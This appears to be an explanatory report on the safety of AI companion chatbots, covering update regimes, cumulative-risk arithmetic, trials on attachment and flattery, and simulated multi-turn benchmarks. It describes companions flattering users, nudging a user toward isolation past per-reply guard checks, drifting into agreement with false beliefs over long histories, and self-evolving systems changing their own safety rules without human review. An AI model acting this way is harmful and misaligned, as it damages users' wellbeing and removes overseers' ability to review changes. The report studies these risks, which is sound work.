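# Should the safety of AI companions be fixed at release or updated as risks accumulate?

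## What does it mean to align a companion once, or to keep its safety up to date?

An AI companion is a chatbot that people return to over weeks or months for company or emotional support. It has a lasting persona and a memory of its user. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples, and general assistants such as ChatGPT also count when people use them this way. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts companions with ELIZA, an early scripted program whose limits users noticed quickly. Large language models can hold long, open-ended conversations that adapt to what the user has said before.

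That adaptation is much of the appeal, but it also makes safety hard to settle in advance. A companion's conversations in month four depend on the previous three months, and developers do most of their alignment work, which is getting a model to behave as intended, before the first month begins.

### How many people use AI companions

Estimates of AI companion use in 2026 run from 4% of US adults to nearly two-thirds of US schoolchildren, mostly because the surveys asked different people different questions. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30,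 one in five use them for emotional support, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a much larger number, classing 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users". The definition is broad enough to include anyone who uses a chatbot for amusement, as 66% of the group did. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely. That is about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's 4%, so the two surveys disagree less than they first appear to. Within the Elon group, 31% consider their chatbot a friend. Most used general assistants, with 83% on ChatGPT and only 8% on Character.AI, so a discussion limited to dedicated companion apps would leave out most of these users.

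Rates among young people are higher. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital interviewed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% used AI for company, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026). In 14 of the countries the pollsters used online, non-random samples, so the figure may not hold for young people in general. In the United States, the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 schoolchildren aged 9 to 17. KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also for company or in moments of stress and loneliness.

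### How developers make a model safe before release

Training starts by teaching the model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. The model is then fluent, but it will continue a cruel message as readily as a kind one.

The next step uses supervised examples, which are desirable replies written by people or by another model following instructions. For a user who writes that nobody would miss them, the example might be a warm answer that asks directly about suicide and gives a crisis line. Training on many such pairs of messages and replies adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that similar replies become more likely.

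Nobody can write an example for every situation, so developers also ask raters to compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict those picks. The main model then answers new messages, and the preference model scores its replies. The developer uses these scores as the reward, adjusting the main model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

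Sharma, McCain and colleagues note in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that human feedback remains central, but developers now also often generate training data from specifications or constitutions, documents that set out how a model should behave. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) describes two such methods. Constitutional AI turns general principles into rule-like constraints. Deliberative Alignment trains the model to recall its written safety specification and reason about it before replying.

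The last layer is a guard model, a separate model that reads a conversation and flags or blocks unsafe replies. Llama Guard and Qwen-Guard are two examples. The guard sorts content into categories of harm, and the operator's software determines what happens to a flagged reply. An operator can replace the guard without changing the main model's weights.

Companions inherit these general methods, and the ratings look like the weakest part for companionship. Sharma and colleagues point out that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences, so a model trained on them may fail to serve users' long-term interests. Suppose a lonely user writes late at night and the model replies that it will always be there. A rater who reads that one exchange would probably approve, but nobody rates the two-hundredth such reply to the same person.

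### What can change after release

A companion's weights usually stay fixed after release, but other parts that shape its replies can still change, and different people control those parts. Chatting with the model does not alter its weights. The companion "remembers" a user because software stores notes or old messages and puts them back into the text the model reads.

| Part | What it does | How it can change | Who decides |
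|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the model's reply to any given text | Retraining, or replacement by a new version | The model's developer, which may be a different company from the one running the app |
| Guard model | Flags or blocks unsafe replies | Retraining, new harm categories, a stricter or looser threshold | The developer or the app's operator |
| System prompt and rules | Standing instructions that come before each conversation, plus product rules such as age limits and break reminders | Someone edits text or settings, often within minutes | The operator; users often set the persona and add their own instructions |
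| Memory of the user | Notes and past messages that software feeds back to the model | Software adds to it as the user talks | Usually nobody, entry by entry; some products let users edit or delete notes |

Users, as well as developers, shape how a companion behaves. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 28% of companion users had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, and 16% had customised its personality. A user who tells a companion never to contradict them changes its behaviour in a way that may affect safety, and no engineer reviews the change.

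The table includes memory, which is not a safeguard but can act as one or weaken one. For example, if the software stores a note that the user dislikes being pointed to helplines, that note is included in the model's input in every later conversation and in effect becomes a safety rule that no one approved.

### Static, updated and self-evolving

*Static alignment* means that the developer sets the safety training and safeguards before release and then leaves them unchanged. *Continuous updating* means that people repeatedly change a deployed system's weights, safeguards or rules, and decide on each change. *Self-evolving safety* means that the system revises its own safeguards from experience, without a person deciding on each change.

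Late in long relationships, a companion might start to agree with users that their friends are not worth the effort. Under static alignment, the fault stays until someone withdraws the product. Under continuous updating, it stays until staff have collected cases, retrained the guard model, tested it and released the new version. A self-evolving system would detect the failure, write itself a new rule and apply it in the next conversation. People might review the rule afterwards, or never. The self-evolving system is faster because it skips the step at which a person could have noticed that the new rule was bad.

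Continuous updating is already ordinary practice. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announces changes to a system in daily use to help it recognise risk that emerges over time. In July 2026 OpenAI described the procedure in more detail for an internal model built to work alone for long periods. After staff saw unwanted behaviour that their tests had missed, they paused access, wrote new tests based on what they had observed, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. OpenAI reasoned that test conditions never perfectly match real use, and this should apply to a companion at least as strongly as to the internal model.

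Self-evolving systems mostly come from work on agents that perform tasks. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey that covers robots and other physical systems, defines self-evolving agents as ones that autonomously modify their own models, memory, tools or workflows. They can differ little from systems that are continuously updated. For example, *CompanionSafe* (2026) presents a guard model for companions that learns from the failures a benchmark exposes. This is continuous updating if staff decide when to run the benchmark, retrain and deploy, but it would be self-evolving safety if the same steps ran in an unattended loop, even though most of the code would be the same.

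A safeguard that adapts to users can still be static by the definitions above. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes guardrails that adjust in real time once a user's behaviour crosses a danger threshold. If engineers fix the threshold and the response before release, such a guardrail can treat two users differently while its rules stay the same.

Most deployed companions combine fixed and changing parts. A typical one might have weights that stay fixed between versions, a guard model updated on a different schedule, a system prompt that staff edit whenever something goes wrong, and a memory that grows on its own. Whether a companion is static or updated is therefore a separate question for each part. Even if the developer never touches it again, the companion will be a slightly different system after six months because its memory keeps growing.

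### Where cumulative risk comes from

Cumulative risk is the risk of harm that grows with repeated exposure, even when each exchange looks acceptable. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper about systems that engage with human emotion, groups harms by how long they take to develop. Single-turn harm comes from one bad reply, such as a wrong answer in a crisis. Multi-turn harm comes from prolonged exposure and can occur even if no single reply is wrong. Long-term harm changes how a person feels and judges in general, often without their noticing. Content moderation mostly covers single-turn harm.

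The timescale does not explain why risk accumulates, though, and at least three mechanisms can cause it. The simplest is *repeated exposure*, in which each reply has the same small chance of being harmful, so frequent users are more likely to receive a harmful one.

Another is *change in the user*. The participants interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) mostly began with schoolwork, planning or searches and moved to personal matters so gradually that many did not notice. A reply that would have suited them at the start may no longer suit them. Elapsed time matters as well as the number of messages. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who raises signs of mental distress ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens within one conversation, but it may point to a worsening condition if it happens across ten weekly sessions. The amount of text is similar, and a model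 that cannot tell the two cases apart may respond wrongly to one.

The third mechanism is *change in the model's behaviour* as context and memory grow. The weights stay the same while the text they process changes, so a model that corrects a false belief in its first reply may go along with it after fifty pages of shared history. Mitchell and colleagues cite research finding that accumulated conversation alone can lead models to give delusional responses.

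The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Making every reply slightly safer reduces repeated exposure but may do little about a user whose needs have shifted. Before release, a developer can look for behaviour that deteriorates over a long history, if the tests are long enough.

### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

Repeated exposure is the one mechanism with a simple formula. Let *p* be the chance that any one exchange is harmful, and *n* the number of exchanges. The chance that a single exchange is harmless is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* are harmless is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, and whatever remains is the chance that something went wrong at least once:

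P(at least one harmful exchange) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each exchange has a *p* = 0.1% chance of being harmful, and a user has *n* = 1,500 exchanges (fifty a day for a month, or ten a day for five months), the chance of at least one harmful exchange is 1 − 0.999^1,500, or about 78%. So a model that is harmless in 99.9% of exchanges will still have at least one harmful exchange with most of its heavy users.

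Exposure to harmful exchanges is concentrated in a minority of heavy users. In the chat histories that Replika and Character.AI users donated to researchers, Nguyen and colleagues counted a mean of 439 turns per user but a median of only 47. If an exchange is one turn from each side, the mean user had about 220 exchanges and the median user about two dozen. At *p* = 0.1%, their chances of at least one harmful exchange are about 20% and 2%, respectively.

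A purely static approach would have to keep *p* below about one in 150,000 for the risk over 1,500 exchanges to stay under 1%. To show that before release with 95% confidence, a developer would need roughly 450,000 representative test exchanges with no harmful ones.

The 0.1% value is illustrative, but not absurd. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, a general assistant, and found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. That rate is per conversation, not per exchange, and it measures potential rather than actual harm. Rates were higher in personal domains such as relationships.

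The formula holds only if *p* is the same in every exchange and for every user, and if one exchange doesn't affect the next. Neither condition is likely to hold. If nine users in ten face no risk and the tenth faces 1% per exchange, the average is still 0.1%. But after 1,500 exchanges, almost every vulnerable user will have received a harmful reply, so the share of users affected is 10%, not the 78% the formula gives. Each vulnerable user will have received about fifteen such replies, which is arguably worse than most users receiving one each.

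Feedback between user and model invalidates the formula more thoroughly, because *p* is no longer a fixed property of the model. Suppose a user grows more attached and writes more intensely, and the model's more intense replies deepen the attachment. Suppose also that *p* rises steadily from 0.01% to 0.19% by the 1,500th exchange. A developer who tests only opening conversations would measure 0.01% and predict a total risk of 14%, but the true figure is again about 78%.

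Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, replace the constant *p* with a model of the relationship. It has five stages:

- using the chatbot as a tool
- attributing thoughts and feelings to it
- adapting one's behaviour to its social role
- emotional attachment that extends into daily life
- displacement of human relationships

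The chance of moving to another stage at the next turn depends on the current stage, the type of reply and the user's profile. A reply that reinforces companionship raises the chance of moving up, while a protective reply raises the chance of moving back down. The same sentence can therefore be harmless at the first stage and risky at the fourth. Movement can go both ways, whereas the chance of "at least one harmful exchange" can only rise. Picano and Niyato tested their method in simulation, so the model is best read as a description of how feedback could work. Nobody has yet measured these transition rates in real relationships at any scale.

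### A history that passes every check

Suppose Dana uses a companion for twelve weeks, and a guard model filters its replies, checking each one separately for threats, sexual content, encouragement of self-harm and the like.

| Week | What Dana writes, in summary | What the companion replies, in summary | Check on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She wants help inviting her friend Priya to dinner | Drafts the invitation and hopes they enjoy it | Pass |
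| 3 | Dinner was tiring; talking here is easier | Is glad she feels at ease and asks about her day | Pass |
| 6 | Priya has invited her out and she doesn't feel like going | Tells her that resting is fine and suggests a film at home | Pass |
| 9 | She can't sleep unless they talk first | Offers a nightly chat and a breathing exercise | Pass |
| 12 | She has stopped answering Priya, who understands her less well | Thanks her for her trust and promises to be there | Pass |

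A strict reviewer might hesitate over the week 12 reply, but a considerate friend could have written any of the others. Yet between the first row and the last, Priya goes from dinner guest to someone Dana no longer answers, and at three points the companion made that slightly easier. The guard model cannot detect this because its input when it scores the week 12 reply doesn't include the week 1 invitation.

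Real conversation histories are harder to interpret than the table because the relevant messages are far apart. Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of emotional overreliance, which they define as reliance on an AI for emotional support that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy. They found at least one related behaviour in 63.2% of 114 companion conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. They observed harm in 10.5% of the conversations, so most conversations with these behaviours showed no visible harm.

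That last figure is why a more sensitive filter is a poor fix. A filter strict enough to block the week 6 reply would also block the same reply to a user who has the flu. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) points to evidence that abrupt refusals can themselves cause distress.

A better fix is to let the safeguard read more of the history, which does not by itself require updating. Picano and Niyato propose a scheme that estimates a user's stage from the conversation so far and chooses replies accordingly, using a planner trained beforehand. A guard model fixed at release could likewise read all twelve weeks and catch Dana's case, provided its builders had thought to look for a friend whom the user stops mentioning.

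## What happens to people over weeks of companion use?

In randomised trials, people who talk to a chatbot most days for three or four weeks show little change in loneliness or mental health on average. Some trials also found that participants grew more attached to the chatbot, or slightly less satisfied with the people around them. Researchers know much less about the effects of use over months, and about whether a minority of users do badly even when the average changes little.

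### Reliance, overreliance and harm

Talking to a companion every evening may help a person or harm them, and Nguyen and colleagues use three terms to tell these cases apart. *Emotional reliance* means turning to an AI for emotional support, which they do not regard as a problem in itself. *Emotional overreliance* is reliance that is compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the user's autonomy. *Relational harm* is a bad outcome that arises from the relationship with the AI, such as distress caused by a reply or a friendship that the user let lapse. It does not include sadness that comes from elsewhere in the user's life.

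Dana, the invented user in the previous section, relied on her companion when she chatted with it at night. Her inability to sleep without the chat was closer to overreliance, and losing Priya as a friend would be harm. Reliance doesn't have to lead to overreliance, or overreliance to harm. Someone can rely on a companion for years and be fine, and a new user can be hurt in the first conversation. In one chat that Nguyen and colleagues read, a man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it asked him for his name.

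In the trials, a higher attachment score means that people rely on the chatbot more. It may point to overreliance, but it is evidence of harm only if something else in their lives gets worse.

### What the trials compared

Only one of the four main trials used a commercial companion app. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The word games provided a comparison for the effects that any daily phone habit might have.

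The other three used general-purpose models, and each varied something about the chatbot or the conversation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, assigned all participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. It split them into nine groups by mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show what would have happened without one.

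In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model tried to form a relationship. They identified a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, that corresponds to joking, showing emotion, claiming life experience and taking an interest in the user. By adjusting its strength, they made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomly assigned the topic, emotional or political, and whether the model could see earlier chats.

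*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) tested three versions of GPT-4o that differed in how much they flattered the user. One affirmed whatever the user thought, a neutral one gave several perspectives without validating language, and a third challenged the user. A fourth group had no AI. Participants held twelve conversations about personal dilemmas.

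| Trial | People | Length | Attachment to the AI | Loneliness, mental health and relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Heavier users more dependent (not randomised) | Slightly less lonely overall, slightly less socialising; no chatbot-free group |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Warm versions raised separation distress by 6 points out of 100 over cold ones | No difference between warm and cold versions |
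| Guingrich and Graziano | 183, of whom 155 finished | 3 weeks | After the trial, 22% carried on with Replika for at least a few days; 62% did so with the games | No difference from word games |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Flattery narrowed the preference for human advice by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale | Satisfaction with real-life interactions 0.2 standard deviations lower than with the neutral AI |

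### Attachment grows while the novelty fades

The clearest evidence on attachment comes from Kirk and colleagues. People with a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended than people with a cold version, and felt better understood, by about 10 points out of 100. They were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. But participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, and only 4 points more by the twentieth.

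Psychologists who study addiction distinguish *wanting* something from *liking* it, since either can change without the other. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by their individual trends and found that 23% wanted the AI more over the month while liking it less. They call this a sign of dependency forming, but it is not a diagnosis. Some of the 23% must have shown this pattern by chance, because the individual trends are noisy.

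The difference between the randomised groups is more trustworthy. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, which is closer to companion use, it was one more for every 11. The first result is borderline because its p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test and would be about 0.05 in the usual two-sided test.

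All these figures compare warm versions with versions deliberately made colder than the model's default, so an ordinary product change would probably have a smaller effect. The amount of warmth still matters for updates, because attachment peaked at 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the unmodified model and 1 is the warmest version, which put people off. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the scores rose over time, and the median 2025 model sat at about 0.28. A developer who made the next version somewhat friendlier would be moving it closer to the level where attachment peaked, and could do so without making any single reply unsafe.

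Much of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may be a reaction to the ending, like the grief some users report after a companion changes. When the study closed, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of 1,506 other people who had talked to the model only once, a month earlier. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

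Flattery had a similar effect in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. Participants who used the sycophantic AI became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family, a shift that appeared early and then held steady. They also felt increasingly understood by the AI over the three weeks, even though the software deleted the chat history after every conversation.

Memory also left most outcomes unchanged in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, although participants noticed when the model remembered them. One exception was that people saw a model with memory as slightly more like a friend. A month of short chats may be too little for memory to matter, and a companion could have far more to remember by the second year.

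People who use a companion do not always become attached to it. When Guingrich and Graziano contacted participants four weeks after their trial, 14 of the 65 Replika users who replied had kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players who had kept playing. But the researchers had assigned the Replika users to the app and paid them to use it, and people who seek out a companion themselves may well respond differently.

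### Loneliness, mood and other people

Kirk and colleagues found no clear effect of an AI's warmth on emotional or social health after a month, a result that deserves as much attention as their findings on attachment. The difference in emotional health between people with warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, the difference was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. These narrow intervals all but rule out more than a small average effect within the month. Warm versions improved people's mood during a chat by 2.5 points out of 100, but that benefit shrank over the weeks.

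The topic of conversation had a small effect. People who discussed emotional matters finished the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics. Compared with participants who had only one conversation, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had stayed level. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional chats may do no direct damage but use up time that could have gone to something better. This interpretation is tentative because it depends on a comparison between two separately recruited studies.

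The null result from Guingrich and Graziano is weaker evidence because the trial was much smaller. With about 78 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.45 standard deviations, more than twice the largest social effect in the table. It could easily have missed a small benefit or harm. The result still counts against the idea that three weeks of Replika makes most people much lonelier.

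Another result from their trial could be good or bad. In the first two weeks, Replika users reported a stronger desire to connect socially than word-game players did, with scores of about 1.95 and about 1.5 on a five-point scale. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater wish for contact with other people. But the questions asked whether participants wanted or needed company, support or someone to talk to "right now", so a high score could equally reflect an unmet need. The difference had disappeared by day 21.

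The more humanlike participants found Replika, the more they said it had helped their relationships. But how humanlike they found it was not linked to their scores on a separate 18-item scale of social health. A developer who relied on satisfaction surveys would have seen a benefit that did not show up in their scores.

Ibrahim and colleagues found the only randomised effect in these trials that points towards harm outside the chat. Participants with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent as much time with other people as before. But several times a week they had talked to an AI that made them feel understood with little effort, and talking to people may have seemed less satisfying by comparison. In support of that explanation, the effect tracked how small the gap had become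 between feeling understood by the AI and by people.

This finding is tentative. The researchers preregistered four main outcomes, and three did not change: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and rating oneself above others. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. They also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, because flattery would matter most there. However, the effect was not limited to people with weak social ties, and the comparison isolates a style of reply that a developer could change in an update.

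Fang and colleagues found that participants as a whole became very slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also socialised slightly less. They note that holidays or the time of year could explain either change. Their most quoted finding is that people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores but did not assign anyone to heavy use. A break-up in week two, for example, could cause both the loneliness and the long chats.

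The results from the randomised part of the same trial are more mixed. At equal usage, people with a voice chatbot were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, although the advantage faded among heavier users. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than those who had open-ended chats. These comparisons are not purely randomised, because the analysis holds daily usage constant even though voice led people to talk for longer (about 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 by text).

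In a smaller randomised trial, Chandra and colleagues assigned 89 people to use a chatbot for emotional conversation for five weeks and 60 to use AI as usual. According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary, the first group grew more attached but not more dependent, and reported enjoying time with other people more as the weeks went on.

### Do distressed users respond differently?

A few people can have serious trouble even when the average effect is small, so it matters whether users who are already struggling change differently over time from other users. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Her*, using role-play companions, which act as a fixed character such as a film hero or a boyfriend.

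One study began with interviews with 16 Australian users, who said they turned to companions when they were low, lonely or anxious. Most felt better while chatting, but the later effects they described varied. One said the benefits appeared after a few months and that the companion had helped to organise their thoughts. Another realised they would now rather talk to the character than to people, and felt bad about it. A third vented to a harsh character, came away angrier, and was blunter with people afterwards.

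For the main study, Deng and colleagues built a site modelled on Character.AI, with 500 popular characters running on GPT-4.1. They recruited 102 adults who already used companions. Participants chatted for about ten minutes a day for seven days, then stopped for seven. They rated their mood with emojis three times on each day of use, and filled in the PHQ-8, a standard eight-item depression questionnaire, on days 0, 7 and 14. An algorithm sorted participants into four groups by their starting scores for depression, loneliness and social anxiety.

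| Group | People | Starting scores | Mood within a day | Depression, week of use | Depression, week after | Exchanges flagged as risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 57 | Low on all three | Rose | No clear change | No clear change | 24% |
| Anxiety-dominant | 12 | High anxiety, moderate loneliness, low depression | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | 6% |
| Mild distress | 10 | High loneliness and anxiety, moderate depression | Rose most | Fell | Reported as rising | 11% |
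| Comorbid risk | 23 | High on all three | Rose slightly | Fell | No clear change | 9% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that companions bring short-term relief that can mask a later decline. Their main evidence for the decline is a rebound in the mild-distress group, but the reported statistics do not support it. Both the text and the appendix give a test statistic of Z = 1.05 with a p-value of 0.040. Z measures how far a result lies from what chance alone would produce, and a Z of 1.05 corresponds to a two-sided p of about 0.29, which is far from significant.

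The p-value is most likely wrong. It would be right if 1.05 were a misprint for 2.05, but the appendix also lists the strength of each trend, and the strength given for the rebound fits 1.05. Chance can therefore probably explain the upward drift in ten people's scores easily. Even after the drift, the group's depression scores were significantly lower on day 14 than on day 0, as were those of the comorbid-risk group.

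The improvements call for the same caution, because the study had no control group. The researchers formed the distressed groups by selecting people with high scores on day 0. Some of those people will have been having an unusually bad week, so their scores would tend to fall by day 7 whatever they did. This effect, called regression to the mean, could account for some or all of the apparent relief. The rise in mood within a day is also hard to attribute to the companion in particular, since ten minutes of any pleasant activity might produce it.

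The anxious group's average mood fell between day 1 and day 6. The researchers tested for trends between many different start and end days. Across the four groups, 24 of these periods were long enough for a trend to reach significance. Two showed a significant trend, both in the anxious group, and they overlapped. Chance alone would produce about one such result. The decline may be real, but it needs to be replicated in more than twelve people.

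The risk counts are more informative. Deng and colleagues ran all 17,305 exchanges through OpenAI's moderation tool and checked the flagged ones by hand. The healthy group had by far the largest share of flagged exchanges, about 24%, nearly all for violence or harassment. Much of this was play. One example of violence is a sword fight narrated by a user and an anime villain, and the example given for harassment is a Spider-Man character complaining about "fat cats".

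A safety system that measured danger by the number of flags would therefore focus on the users who were doing best. For self-harm, however, the comorbid-risk group had nearly twice as many flagged exchanges per person as the healthy group (26 among 23 people, compared with 36 among 57). These numbers are small, and one or two users could account for many of the flags, but they suggest that the type of flag is more useful than the total.

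Deng and colleagues also report that flags came at more irregular times in the vulnerable groups, and they argue that static safeguards will therefore miss such users. Group size may explain the irregularity. An average over 10 people varies about 2.4 times as much from day to day as an average over 57, even if the individuals behave identically. The case for adaptive safeguards may still be right, but this pattern adds little support for it.

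The character's role may matter too. Mentors and supportive friends lifted mood in all four groups. Romantic companions had more varied effects, and in the comorbid-risk group mood fell slightly during those chats, though not significantly. If larger studies confirm this, an operator could change which characters it recommends without any retraining.

### What users' own chat histories add

In trials and two-week studies, researchers tell participants when to chat and sometimes what to chat about. Nguyen and colleagues instead analysed donated histories, which show how people use companions without those instructions. Behaviours related to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the 114 conversations but only 9.8% of user messages, and 10.5% of conversations showed harm.

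Nguyen and colleagues looked for 14 behaviours and say that no single one establishes overreliance, so the 63.2% is not the share of users who were overreliant. The most frequent behaviours by far were sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, neither of which is compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing on its own. The researchers applied the second label to one user for asking a character about its life as a spy. The behaviours were also very unevenly spread, with five conversations containing 61% of the messages that showed any of them.

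The harm figure comes from 12 conversations, in which the harms varied widely in severity. Negative emotion was the most common category. One user was irritated that a companion seemed to blame them for problems with their boyfriend. Another felt guilty for not making enough time for the AI. After a companion suggested therapy, a third user said they could not afford it and were beginning to hate themselves.

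Harm often appeared alongside overreliance, partly because their definitions overlap. The overreliance behaviours include "emotional dependence" and the harms include "dependency", so a message in which someone depends heavily on the AI can count as both. The study also cannot show whether the overreliance or the harm came first.

Nguyen and colleagues tested three open-weight language models as detectors of these behaviours, and 12 of the 14 behaviours met the study's threshold for satisfactory detection with at least one set-up. The two that did not were compulsively returning to the chat and saying that one no longer needs to talk to others. Both are close to the core of overreliance, and they were also the rarest behaviours, with one and five examples in the dataset. Compulsive return may be easier to detect from login times than from what users write.

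Detection would be harder in a real product. In the tests, one message in five was a true example, but users treated the AI as a genuine companion in only 3.6% of messages in the full collection. The best detector for that behaviour scored 0.70 on F1, a measure that combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. If both shares were 70% in the test, only about a quarter of its flags would be correct at the 3.6% rate. That might be good enough for choosing which conversations to review, but it would be a poor basis for interrupting someone.

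Most of these histories are too short to provide the long-term evidence that the trials lack. Among the 63 users whose files had usable timestamps, the median history spanned 0.1 days, or about two and a half hours. The mean was 92 days because a minority of very long histories raised it, so some people's records do cover months of use, but perhaps not many. Nguyen and colleagues say that coverage was too uneven to trace consistently how behaviours recurred or escalated, so the collection does not show how a typical relationship changes over time.

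### What is known about harm over months

No randomised trial described here lasted longer than five weeks. Among the studies of new companion users that Guingrich and Graziano reviewed, the longest followed 28 people on Replika for 12 weeks, with surveys and interviews. Participants described relationships that formed gradually, much as human ones do. Mitchell and colleagues list the study as a randomised trial, but Guingrich and Graziano mention no comparison group, and without one the study cannot show what Replika caused.

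Twelve of the 16 users whom Deng and colleagues interviewed had been using companions for four months or more, and they reported both lasting benefits and growing dependence. The interviews show that both happen but not how often, partly because people who gave up on companions early, or who were in serious distress, were unlikely to be in the sample.

Extrapolating the trial results does not work either. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week on a 100-point scale. At that rate it would rise by about 100 points in a year, which is impossible for anyone who starts much above zero. The increase must slow or reverse at some point, but nobody has measured when. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise leave open whether the effects of flattery grow or level off.

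The trials may also understate the effects on committed users. Their participants were adults who mostly talked for five or ten minutes a day, and most of those in the study by Fang and colleagues had never used a companion app. One result suggests that artificial set-ups still reflect some of what happens in real use. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 existing companion users talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, participants' views of it began to converge on their views of their own companions. But they may have carried over habits from those companions to the new chatbot.

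There is good evidence that light use does not cause large average harm to adults within a month, and that design choices such as warmth and flattery change how attached people become in that time. The frequency of harm over longer periods is unknown. A developer who fixes a companion's safeguards at release is relying on trial evidence that covers only about five weeks, while many of the relationships will last much longer. That is a strong reason to keep monitoring users' outcomes after release, but a weaker reason to keep changing the product, because nobody has yet shown which changes would help over months.

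The most serious cases reach researchers through court records. A team at Carnegie Mellon University is studying documents from lawsuits over alleged chatbot harms, partly because private conversations are so hard to obtain (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). These records can show how a relationship escalated, but they contain allegations and include only cases that ended badly enough for someone to sue. The team is also simulating conversations between chatbots and artificial users. A simulation can cover months of conversation without exposing anyone to harm, but it cannot measure how those months would affect a real person.

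## Do models stay safe as a simulated relationship lengthens?

In simulated conversations, models playing companions are more likely to fail at least once when the conversation is longer. Longer conversations give them more chances to fail, so this alone doesn't show that their behavior gets worse over time. Tests that hold length constant suggest that a conversation's content matters more than its length. But in two other tests, models behaved worse deep into a conversation, and the reason is still unclear.

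### How a simulated conversation works

Most of these tests use three language models. One plays the user, following a description of a person and a situation. Another, the model being tested, plays the companion. A third, the judge, reads the transcript and decides whether the companion's replies were safe.

CompanionEval, the benchmark in *CompanionSafe*, follows this design. It divides 13 categories of harm into 135 specific behaviours, such as dismissing the user's feelings as trivial, and has 100 settings per category, or 1,300 in total. Each setting combines a user, a companion character suited to that user, and a two-sentence scenario that invites the behaviour. In an invented example, a recently divorced nurse messages a companion playing a blunt old friend after a bad shift and asks whether she is overreacting.

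Gemini 3.8 Flash plays the user and is told which behaviour is under test. It is instructed to steer towards that behaviour while staying in character, and to keep up the pressure if the companion deflects or reassures. The companion model receives only its character description and the conversation so far.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, gives each conversation a single label. One unsafe reply is enough for the whole conversation to be labeled unsafe, even if the companion corrects itself in the next message. On 390 conversations, its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators (kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

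The researchers tested ten general-purpose models in companion roles, not commercial companion apps. They generated separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns, where a turn is one message from each side.

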